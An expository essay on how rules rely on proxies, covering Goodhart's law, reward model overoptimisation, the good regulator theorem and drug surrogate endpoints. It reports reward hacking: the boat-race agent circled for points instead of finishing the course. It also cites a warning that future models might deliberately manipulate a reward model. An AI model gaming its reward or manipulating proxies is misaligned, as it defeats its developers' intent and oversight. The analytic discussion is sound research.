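# Proxy Measures and Full Semantic Models in the Governance of Advanced Technology

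## Proxies, full accounts and four ways a proxy fails

In the governance of technology, a proxy is something observable that a rule refers to in place of the outcome its makers care about. Rules use proxies because they must refer to something an inspector or a court can check, and the outcome itself usually can't be checked. A drug agency wants patients to live longer, but often has only a laboratory marker to judge by. A government that fears catastrophic misuse of an AI model can count the arithmetic operations used to train it.

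The stock example in legal philosophy is H. L. A. Hart's rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart used the example to show that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones around it, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, challenged the core as well, with the example of a Second World War truck that local patriots mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but the rule was hardly meant to keep it out.

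*The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, treats "vehicle" as a proxy term. The drafter presumably cared about safety, clean air, quiet, or some weighted mixture that nobody could fully write out, and settled for a word that a park warden can apply. The article uses "governance misspecification" to describe what happens when a legal rule relies on a proxy term or metric and the proxy fails. The name comes from AI research, where designers who cannot state exactly what they want often reward a system for something measurable. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. The program drove in circles to collect power-ups, crashed repeatedly and never finished the course.

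If the park rule exists only to spare visitors diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because it also keeps out vehicles that emit none. If it exists to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because people can carry speakers in by hand. Some misfit is tolerable. A speed limit of 55 catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely.

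A proxy can also come to fit its purpose less well after the rule is written. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then turned to a missile that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit. An object is not "in orbit" until it has gone round the Earth once, so the missile complied with the treaty, and it could approach without being detected by the American early-warning system. US export controls on supercomputers failed more gradually. In 1991 the government defined a supercomputer as a machine capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised the threshold six times by the end of 2000, to 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet controls of this type stayed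 in force until 2006.

The article proposes sensible, modest remedies: state the purpose in the text of the rule, review the proxy periodically, update it quickly, and use a direct rule instead of a proxy where workable. American antitrust law, for example, declares combinations in restraint of trade illegal. The article acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work, and that agencies often treat periodic review as a formality.

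### From inputs to a complete account

The *target* is what a rulemaker wants to secure or prevent, such as patients' survival or catastrophic misuse. A *proxy* is an observable quantity that the rulemaker uses instead, because nobody can measure the target directly or in time. A *threshold* is the value of a proxy at which a duty, a safeguard or a halt takes effect. A *full semantic model* is an account of a system complete enough to state what its internal states represent and how it will act in untested situations. Nobody has such an account of a large language model, but an engineer can write one for an old thermostat, in which the bend in a metal strip represents the room's temperature and the boiler fires when the bend passes a set point.

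Ways of assessing a system range from crude proxies to a full account of it. The crudest proxies are inputs, such as money, chips and computation. An outsider can count them, sometimes before the system exists, but they carry little information about what it will do. Behaviour, such as exam scores or conduct in a staged test, is closer to the target, but a test samples only some situations and the rule has to hold in the others too. Partial readings of a system's internals come next. These include the text in which a model works through a problem, and patterns of internal activity that researchers have learned to associate with a concept. Someone with a full account could derive the system's conduct instead of sampling it, though they would still have to decide which conduct they wanted.

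### Goodhart's law

Central banks in the 1970s used the money supply to guide policy because its growth had moved together with spending and prices. Those relationships loosened after the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74, but the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that they seemed to break down worst for the quantities that the banks had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In a recollection reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line". *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank paper of 1986, cites some support for it from a comparison of several developed economies, where the monetary aggregate that policy targeted in each country behaved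 differently from the other aggregates.

The psychologist Donald Campbell had noticed the problem first, and independently, as Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*. Campbell was writing about social statistics. The more weight an indicator carries in decisions, he held, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. The wording that most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who in 1997 was discussing audit in British universities. (Her "target" is the number that people aim at. In the terms above that is the proxy.)

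*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four of the failures that had come to be called Goodhart's law. In its basic setting, a regulator can see a metric but not the goal, and accepts every state of the world in which the metric reaches some cutoff.

- *Regressional.* The proxy equals the target plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone.
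- *Extremal.* Hard selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds: the tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal.* The regulator's own intervention changes the relationship, as when a planner builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind.
- *Adversarial.* Someone with other goals exploits the regulator's choice of proxy, as in the story (possibly a legend) that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

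The four failures call for different responses. The regressional effect occurs with every inexact measure, but it is the mildest of the four, and anyone who knows how noisy the measure is can correct for it with arithmetic. Extremal failure is harder to predict because data from the ordinary range may show no sign of it. The usual advice is to stop selecting before going outside that range. The remedy for causal failure is to check, before acting, that changing the proxy changes the target. There is no general remedy for adversarial failure. Keeping the metric secret may work for a while, but it is an awkward policy for a public regulator. Several of these failures can also occur together, since people who game a metric often do so by pushing the system into an extreme state.

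### How much a high score is worth

The regressional case is simple enough to work through. Let V be the target and E the error in measuring it. Both are standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1), each independent of the other, and the proxy is U = V + E. Someone picks out a case that scores U = 3. How good is it really? V and E have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each supplies half of the total, and the expected V is 1.5. More generally, for normal variables with mean zero,

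expected V = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

If the error's standard deviation doubles, its variance becomes 4, and the same score of 3 is worth only 0.6.

About one case in sixty scores 3 or more. Choosing the case at the same rank by V itself would give a V of about 2.1, so selecting on the proxy loses some V. The loss is bounded, though, because every extra point of U still brings half a point of V, and the case with the highest score remains the best bet.

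That reassurance depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. With normal errors, a very high U most likely comes from a fairly large V and a fairly large E together, since a single enormous value of either would be rarer. With heavy-tailed errors, a single enormous error is the more likely explanation. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results for independent V and E in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the target's, the expected V falls back to its average without selection as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the expected V grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows similarly that when errors follow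 a power law with a heavier tail than the target's, a higher proxy goes with a lower target among the top scores.

A small change to the example produces the same pattern. Suppose the measuring instrument works as before 999 times in 1,000, and on the remaining occasion it breaks and returns an error with a standard deviation of 10. (Strictly, this mixture is not heavy-tailed, but it behaves that way over the range shown.)

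| Proxy score U | Expected V, normal errors | Expected V, instrument sometimes breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.21 |

About 96 in 100 cases with a score of 7 are broken instruments. A regulator who had checked the proxy only on scores up to 3 would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Over-optimising a reward model

AI developers can measure this effect in the laboratory, because training a language model involves a proxy. Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the developer adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of text. Its average error at this task is the pretraining loss. The resulting model can continue almost any text, helpfully or not. Developers often then train it for a shorter period to imitate human-written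 examples. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces answers or takes actions, which are scored, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's score is then a proxy for the target, people's actual preferences.

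The classic measurement, from the era of GPT-3, is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers wanted to track the target while a model optimised the proxy, but collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and treated its preferences as true by definition. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score along the way. They did this with reinforcement learning and with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

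The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. To plot this the team needed a measure of how much optimisation had taken place, and they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how far the optimised model's distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With d for the square root of that divergence and R for the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted were

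R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets the initial rate of improvement and β the strength of the decline. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at d = α/β, beyond which the optimised model is worse than the starting model. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000, held when tested up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

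Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the initial slope to the regressional form of Goodhart's law and most of the decline to the extremal form. Ordinary noise cannot be the only cause, because with normally distributed errors the gold score would never fall. An extremal failure could occur if, for instance, longer answers are always better in the training data, since a proxy may then keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Heavy-tailed noise could also make the gold score fall, but there is little evidence for it. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models, found them mostly consistent with light tails, and thought it likely that real errors are not independent of quality. Those were not the 2022 models, so the evidence is indirect, but it fits the extremal explanation better.

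Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4's judgments were the gold standard, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports the effect across a wide range of simulated environments and reward functions, most of them unrelated to language.

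The 2022 experiments left open how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that with M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, so once K passes log M, further optimisation brings no gain and risks harm. More data helps, but slowly. If the formula held exactly, doubling the attainable gain would mean raising M to its fourth power, from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The team tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, and the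 predicted curve fitted clearly better only for larger proxies. The evidence for slow returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

In most of these language-model experiments, another model stands in for the human judges, so the experiments leave out any gap between what people choose and what they want. The 2022 study also left out the adversarial variant. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that their scaling laws might break down once models could.

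## Does a regulator need a model of what it regulates?

If any proxy can fail, perhaps regulators should instead learn how the system works. The best-known general argument for this comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In cybernetics, a "regulator" is anything that keeps something else steady, such as a thermostat, an autopilot, a brain or a government agency. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anyone who regulates a complex system successfully must have built a model of it, whether on purpose or by gradually improving the regulator. They thought this would give neurology a theoretical foundation, since it implied that the brain has to model its surroundings.

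### The good regulator theorem

One of their examples is a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant. The *disturbances* are whatever varies from shot to shot, such as the bird's angle, the wind and the light. The *system* is the bird and the gun, the *regulator* is whatever in the hunter's brain directs the shot, and the *outcome* is a hit or a miss. The system's state S and the regulator's response R together determine the outcome Z.

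Success could mean that the outcome always falls within a set of good ones. Conant and Ashby mention that definition but adopt another, on which a regulator is optimal if it makes the *entropy* of the outcome as small as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy measures unpredictability. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the outcome is always the same and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely.

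In the proof, the frequency of each system state is fixed, and a regulator is defined by the probability of each response in each state. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response in a certain state and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes' overall probabilities more unequal, always lowers the entropy (a 50:50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, a 60:40 split 0.97), so the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, therefore, all the responses that occur in a given state lead to the same outcome. All but one of them are unnecessary, and removing them leaves a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state.

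Conant and Ashby conclude that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from system states to responses. They accept that other regulators may do equally well without being mappings, but call these unnecessarily complex.

### Requisite variety

The theorem does not specify how many different responses the mapping needs. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, had already used a game to work out a lower limit. One player picks a disturbance, the regulator sees it and picks a response, and a table gives the outcome. The regulator tries to produce as few different outcomes as possible over many rounds. Ashby assumes that any single response gives a different outcome for every disturbance, so the regulator cannot succeed by always giving the same response.

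Here is such a table, with nine disturbances, three responses (α, β and γ) and nine possible outcomes (a to i).

| Disturbance | α | β | γ | Best response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c | α | a |
| 2 | b | c | a | γ | a |
| 3 | c | a | b | β | a |
| 4 | d | e | f | α | d |
| 5 | e | f | d | γ | d |
| 6 | f | d | e | β | d |
| 7 | g | h | i | α | g |
| 8 | h | i | g | γ | g |
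| 9 | i | g | h | β | g |

The regulator reduces nine outcomes to three, the fewest any strategy can achieve. Each outcome appears at most once in each of the three columns, so it can cover at most three rows, and covering all nine rows takes at least three outcomes. By the same reasoning, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. This is only a lower bound, and in the nine-by-three table that Ashby printed, the best strategy leaves five.

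On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction. If V stands for the logarithm of the number of possibilities,

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Ashby called this the law of requisite variety and summarized it as "only variety can destroy variety." The law follows from how letters can be arranged in a rectangular table, so it doesn't depend on experiment. It limits what a regulator can do with little information. An agency that learns only whether a system is above or below a threshold can make at most two different responses, so under Ashby's assumption it can at best halve the number of outcomes.

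The assumption matters because many systems absorb disturbances without a regulator's help. A tortoise's shell protects it from bites and blows whether or not the tortoise knows what is attacking it. Ashby contrasts the tortoise with a fencer, who wears no armour and has to read every thrust. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short reference entry, subtracts a further term K from the right-hand side to account for passive buffering like the shell's. If each outcome could appear three times in a column, three responses might be enough to reduce nine disturbances to a single outcome.

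### From the theorem to policy

In the 1970 paper's proof, a "model" is a mapping that assigns one response to each state of the system. The proof therefore supports much less than the title, which sounds like an argument that nobody can govern an AI system without a full account of it. A thermostat that turns the boiler on below 19 °C and off above it qualifies as a model of the room, though it contains nothing about insulation, weather or the people who open the windows. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a rule that gives the same response in every state is a mapping. The proof also assumes that the frequencies of the system's states stay constant, or change slowly enough for the regulator to adjust. The theorem gives no guidance about untested situations, where a full semantic model would be most useful.

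Conant and Ashby did see a weakness in the thermostat's method. It corrects errors, so the room has to cool before the heating starts, and some variation always remains. A cow does better because nerves in its skin detect the icy air that would cool it, and its blood temperature rises without falling first. This is a decent argument for governing by early indicators instead of waiting for accidents, but an early indicator can be a proxy.

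In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that the theorem's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. His first main complaint was that the notion of a model is nearly empty, since a regulator that merely copies the system's state would count as one. His second was that the proof lets the regulator see that state directly, so it has nothing to infer. Entropy is also an odd measure of success. A commenter on the post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A cleaner who fights the rubbish will sometimes fail, which makes the outcome unpredictable, while one who does nothing leaves the streets reliably filthy and counts as optimal. Others replied that "good" here means only "regular", and that one can define the outcome so that low entropy coincides with high value. That is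 fair, but someone then has to specify how valuable each outcome is.

Wentworth's repair replaces entropy with expected utility and adds a memory. The regulator receives some data X about the system, stores a summary M, and discards the rest. Later it receives more data Y and has to act on M and Y alone. He proves that M must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities that X supports about the system's state, on four conditions:

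1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. Information arrives in stages, and the regulator must carry some of it forward.
3. Storage is costly, so the summary contains no more than those decisions need.
4. The later data can pose many different problems. For any two different sets of probabilities about the system, some value of Y makes the best action differ.

The first and fourth conditions require the summary to preserve every relevant difference, and the third removes everything else. A doctor leaving a note for the next shift can write one word if the only decision ahead is whether to discharge the patient. But if any emergency might occur, and each calls for different facts, the note has to contain everything the doctor has learned about the patient's condition. Wentworth's "model" is a real model because it represents the state of the system separately from any particular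 response, but the regulator needs it only because so many different decisions may depend on it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the claim that every good regulator has a model but changed what it means to have one. Their agent and environment are deterministic and move in discrete steps, and the agent need not observe everything. An observer picks a set of good joint states. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty subset of those states is closed, meaning that the agent and environment never leave it once they are in it. The observer can then attribute to each internal state of the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the closed subset. The theorem is that the agent regulates successfully exactly when these attributed beliefs update consistently with its actions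 and sensor readings and always imply that its goal is met.

This covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the door is somewhere acceptable. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues conclude that some models are trivial, and they reject the advice Conant and Ashby drew from their theorem, that a designer should always begin by building a model. Policymakers can't use a theorem that a doorstop satisfies to work out how much an agency has to understand.

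### What general agents must encode

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved a stronger result about a more demanding kind of regulator. Their regulator is an agent, a program that can be given any goal from a large class and chooses actions to reach it. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent sees the current state and doesn't randomise. For every goal in the class, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. They define a *world model* as a table of the probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

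They prove that anyone who can watch such an agent's choices can reconstruct this table. Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens with an unknown probability P. Give it a goal with two branches: either start by turning left and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or start by turning right and have it open more than k times. A competent agent takes the likelier branch, so its first move reveals which one that is. Raise k from zero, and the agent switches from right to left at about 100P. If it switches at 35, the door opens roughly 35% of the time. The error in the estimate is at most

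√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.075 for sequences of 101 sub-goals and 0.0075 for sequences of 10,001. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the team recovered accurate tables even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average.

A second theorem limits the first. If all of an agent's goals concern only the next step, no one can infer anything about the probabilities from its choices, even if they are perfect, and the agent doesn't need to have learned them. An agent needs a world model when it has to pursue long sequences of goals.

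Later work tested how much the result depends on the other assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents that randomise, if δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the environment. The proof holds even for an agent that can't tell any state from any other, because the goals refer to the true states and the agent can reach them by moving almost at random. Only its first choice depends on the probabilities. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, it may need no world model at all. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also make the result false.

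All this concerns what a controller has to encode about its environment. In AI governance, the controller is a developer or an agency, and the AI system is part of the environment. By this theorem, an agency would need something like a predictive model of an AI system if it had to steer the system through any long sequence of goals. No agency has to do this, because agencies have few goals and many of them are prohibitions.

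Richens and colleagues also suggest extracting world models from capable AI agents to help people check whether the agents' plans are safe. That could be useful, but it would only partly describe the agent. The method takes the agent's goals as known and recovers how its environment works, so it can't reveal what the agent will pursue when nobody has given it a goal. It also doesn't show that the agent uses the recovered table to plan. The phrase "world model" is also confusing because, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, people apply it to video generators and learned simulators too.

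### Prices and forests

Ashby did not think a regulator had to know everything. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he wrote that the observer of a very large system must give up any ambition to know the whole and look for partial knowledge that is sufficient for the purpose. An engineer who considered every atom, for example, would never build a bridge.

Friedrich Hayek had made a bolder case in economics. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and can't be gathered in one place. Much of it is local and short-lived, like a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. A planning office would have to work from statistics, which leave out such details. Prices coordinate people anyway. Suppose tin becomes scarce because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it.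 The price rises, people use less of it, and makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly any of them knows or needs to know the cause.

The price of tin is an impressive proxy for its scarcity, but each shipper and manufacturer in Hayek's economy also has a small model, and together they supply the variety of responses that Ashby's law requires. Hayek argues against putting the whole model in one office. His argument also relies on prices moving whenever conditions change. Legal proxies usually don't adjust this way, and the American definition of a supercomputer, for example, stayed the same until an official revised it.

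The political scientist James C. Scott shared Hayek's respect for local knowledge, but in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) he described how a simplified measure can harm the things it omits. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began managing state forests for timber yield. They drew up tables of how much wood a standard tree would provide, then replanted the forests to fit the tables, with rows of a single species (often Norway spruce), all the same age, and no undergrowth. Peasants lost fodder, thatch, medicinal plants and game. The first generation of trees grew very well on soil that the old mixed forest had built up, but the second did much worse, and some stands lost a fifth or more of their yield. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and reintroduced ant colonies to replace what earlier foresters had removed.

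The foresters' table of timber volumes left out birds and ants, but Scott's more important point is that they remade the forest to fit the table and so destroyed things the timber itself depended on. His criticism also applies to markets, since the foresters were after revenue and he regarded large-scale capitalism as a simplifier much like the state. Still, the case for a complete model is weaker than it seems from this story. No ecologist of 1780 could have supplied one, and the damage took about a century to become obvious. Foresters could have limited the damage with cruder precautions, such as keeping part of each forest mixed and comparing it with the rest.

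### How finely a regulator must distinguish

In the nine-row table above, a regulator who wants the fewest possible outcomes has to sort the disturbances into three groups, because the best response is α for 1, 4 and 7, γ for 2, 5 and 8, and β for 3, 6 and 9. Suppose instead that only outcomes c, f and i are disasters and the rest are tolerable. Then the regulator only needs to know whether the disturbance is 3, 6 or 9, and can respond with β if it is and α if it isn't.

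The case for thresholds is right that a rule aimed only at preventing catastrophe may need very few distinctions, since how much a regulator must distinguish depends on how finely it has to control outcomes. But they have to be the right distinctions. A gauge that separates disturbances 1 to 4 from 5 to 9 also makes only one distinction, but it is useless here because whichever response the regulator assigns to each group, some disturbance in that group leads to a disaster. Ashby's law gives the minimum number of distinctions, but the regulator has to study the system itself to find out which ones matter and whether a measurable quantity still tracks them once people have reason to game it.

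## Drug approval: laboratory markers in place of survival

A *surrogate endpoint* is a marker that a trial uses in place of an outcome such as survival. Researchers can test whether the marker tracks that outcome by giving a drug to some patients and a placebo to others, measuring the marker, and then waiting to see who lives. A trial may need only a few hundred volunteers and a few months to show that a drug lowers blood pressure, but it takes thousands of volunteers and several years to count the strokes the drug prevents. Trials of HIV drugs measure the virus in the blood, and many cancer trials measure whether tumours shrink. When a disease is fatal, waiting for survival results also means that some patients whom the drug would have helped die before the trial ends.

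### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Many survivors then have extra beats, in which one of the main pumping chambers contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes unless someone restores a normal one. Survivors with extra beats were also more likely to die. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) notes that several drugs suppressed the beats very well and that doctors often prescribed them. Evidence supported each step of the reasoning, but nobody had shown that patients who took the drugs lived longer.

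Deaths in a small trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, had been a warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide died within six weeks, against one of the 47 on placebo. Among patients whose heart rhythms the researchers could still record in the sixth week, severe arrhythmias were much rarer on the drug (2 of 24, against 13 of 34 on placebo). The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmias, and added that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

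The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute designed such a study. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, records that 27 centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to randomise 4,400. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first tried the drugs openly on each patient, then randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed to receive a drug or a placebo. Limiting the comparison to these patients gave the theory its best chance of being confirmed.

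In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, Echt and colleagues counted these deaths:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of the 665 patients on it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of the 660 who did not take it, and the investigators stopped this part of the trial early too.

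The usual explanation for the excess deaths is that the drugs slow the heart's electrical impulse by blocking the channels through which sodium enters heart cells. Slower conduction can prevent an extra beat, but in scarred muscle, or muscle short of blood, it can also let an impulse travel in a circle and keep re-exciting the heart, which produces a fast, sustained and often fatal rhythm. The data fit this reasonably well. Non-fatal cardiac events were about equally common in both groups, so the drugs may have made emergencies deadlier without making them more frequent. Still, Echt and colleagues wrote in 1991 that the mechanism of the excess deaths was unknown, and most of the extra non-arrhythmic deaths came from new heart attacks with shock, which a circling impulse doesn't obviously explain.

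This was a causal Goodhart failure, in which the intervention itself broke the link between marker and outcome. The proxy could fail this way without anyone gaming it.

### What a valid surrogate has to do

In the same month that encainide and flecainide were dropping out of the trial, the statistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that a test of whether a treatment affects the marker should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Healthcare Economist's *Surrogate Outcomes and the Prentice Criteria* (2019) sets out the criteria in their common form. With D for the drug, S for the surrogate and O for the outcome, they are:

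1. The drug affects the outcome: P(O | D) ≠ P(O).
2. The drug affects the surrogate: P(S | D) ≠ P(S).
3. The surrogate carries information about the outcome: P(O | S) ≠ P(O).
4. Given the surrogate, the outcome is independent of the drug: P(O | S, D) = P(O | S).

The last condition matters most. If a doctor already knows how a patient's marker has behaved, learning which treatment the patient received must not change the estimate of their risk. Roughly, the drug's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the marker.

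Suppose that 80% of untreated patients have frequent extra beats and a drug reduces this to 20%. Suppose also that 10% of patients with frequent beats die within a year, and 4% of the others. If the fourth condition holds, deaths fall from 8.8% to 5.2%. For any marker that is simply present or absent,

change in death rate = change in the marker's frequency × difference in death rate between patients with and without it,

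which here is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 percentage points. Now let the drug also add 5 points to everyone's risk by some other route. The death rate on the drug becomes 10.2%, worse than no treatment at all, while the marker looks exactly as good as before.

A causal diagram shows how this can happen. Arrows run from causes to effects.

```
damaged muscle ───────────────────────┐
      │                               ▼
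      └─────▶ extra beats ───(?)──▶ death
                   ▲                  ▲
        suppresses │                  │ sets off lethal rhythms
                   └────── drug ──────┘
```

The arrow on the right shows the drug's second route to the outcome, which violates Prentice's fourth condition. The arrow with a question mark may also be weak or missing. Damaged heart muscle causes extra beats and also kills patients in other ways, so the beats would predict death even if they were harmless. If they were harmless, a drug that only removed them would not prevent any deaths.

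Prentice used breast cancer screening to show how demanding the condition is. If researchers counted advanced cancers instead of deaths, their definition of "advanced" would have to be broad enough that women without such a cancer had almost no risk of dying from the disease, yet strict enough that, once a woman had one, earlier screening made no difference to her chance of survival. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet. He also stressed that a marker is a surrogate only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol.

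He was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea, and cited a large American trial in which people in the intervention group lowered their blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less, but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected. The criteria are also hard to verify, and match Prentice's definition exactly only when the endpoints are binary (Molenberghs et al., 2002). Verifying them also takes data on the true outcome, which the researchers hoped to do without.

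### Checking a marker across many trials

An alternative is to ask how well a marker has predicted results in the past. Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues, in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, separate validation at the level of the individual from validation at the level of the trial. At the individual level, the question is whether patients with better markers do better. Extra beats passed that test. At the trial level, researchers collect many randomised trials and estimate two numbers for each trial i: the treatment's effect on the marker, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome, βᵢ. They then fit a line,

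βᵢ = a + bαᵢ + error,

and see how much of the variation in β it explains. If the share (R²) is close to 1, treatments that improve the marker more also improve survival more, and the line gives an estimate of how large an effect on the marker has to be before a survival gain is likely.

This method can work even if some of the drug's effects bypass the marker, provided those effects are small or vary with the marker in a regular way. A regulator can also use it without knowing why the marker works. The main drawback is that it requires many earlier trials that measured the true outcome, and a drug with a new mechanism may not fit the relationship found in older drugs. In cancer the results have been disappointing. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, report that earlier research found only a weak to moderate association between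 the usual markers, such as tumour response, and how long or how well patients live.

### HIV and Alzheimer's disease

HIV viral load, the number of copies of the virus's genetic material in a millilitre of blood, is the standard example of a laboratory marker that successfully stood in for survival. In the mid-1990s researchers could compare it with progression to AIDS and death in trials that had recorded both. Patients whose viral load fell further did better, and the fall accounted for much of the benefit of treatment. By the end of the decade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for regular approval. The national results of combination therapy also supported the marker, as American deaths from AIDS fell by more than 40% in 1997.

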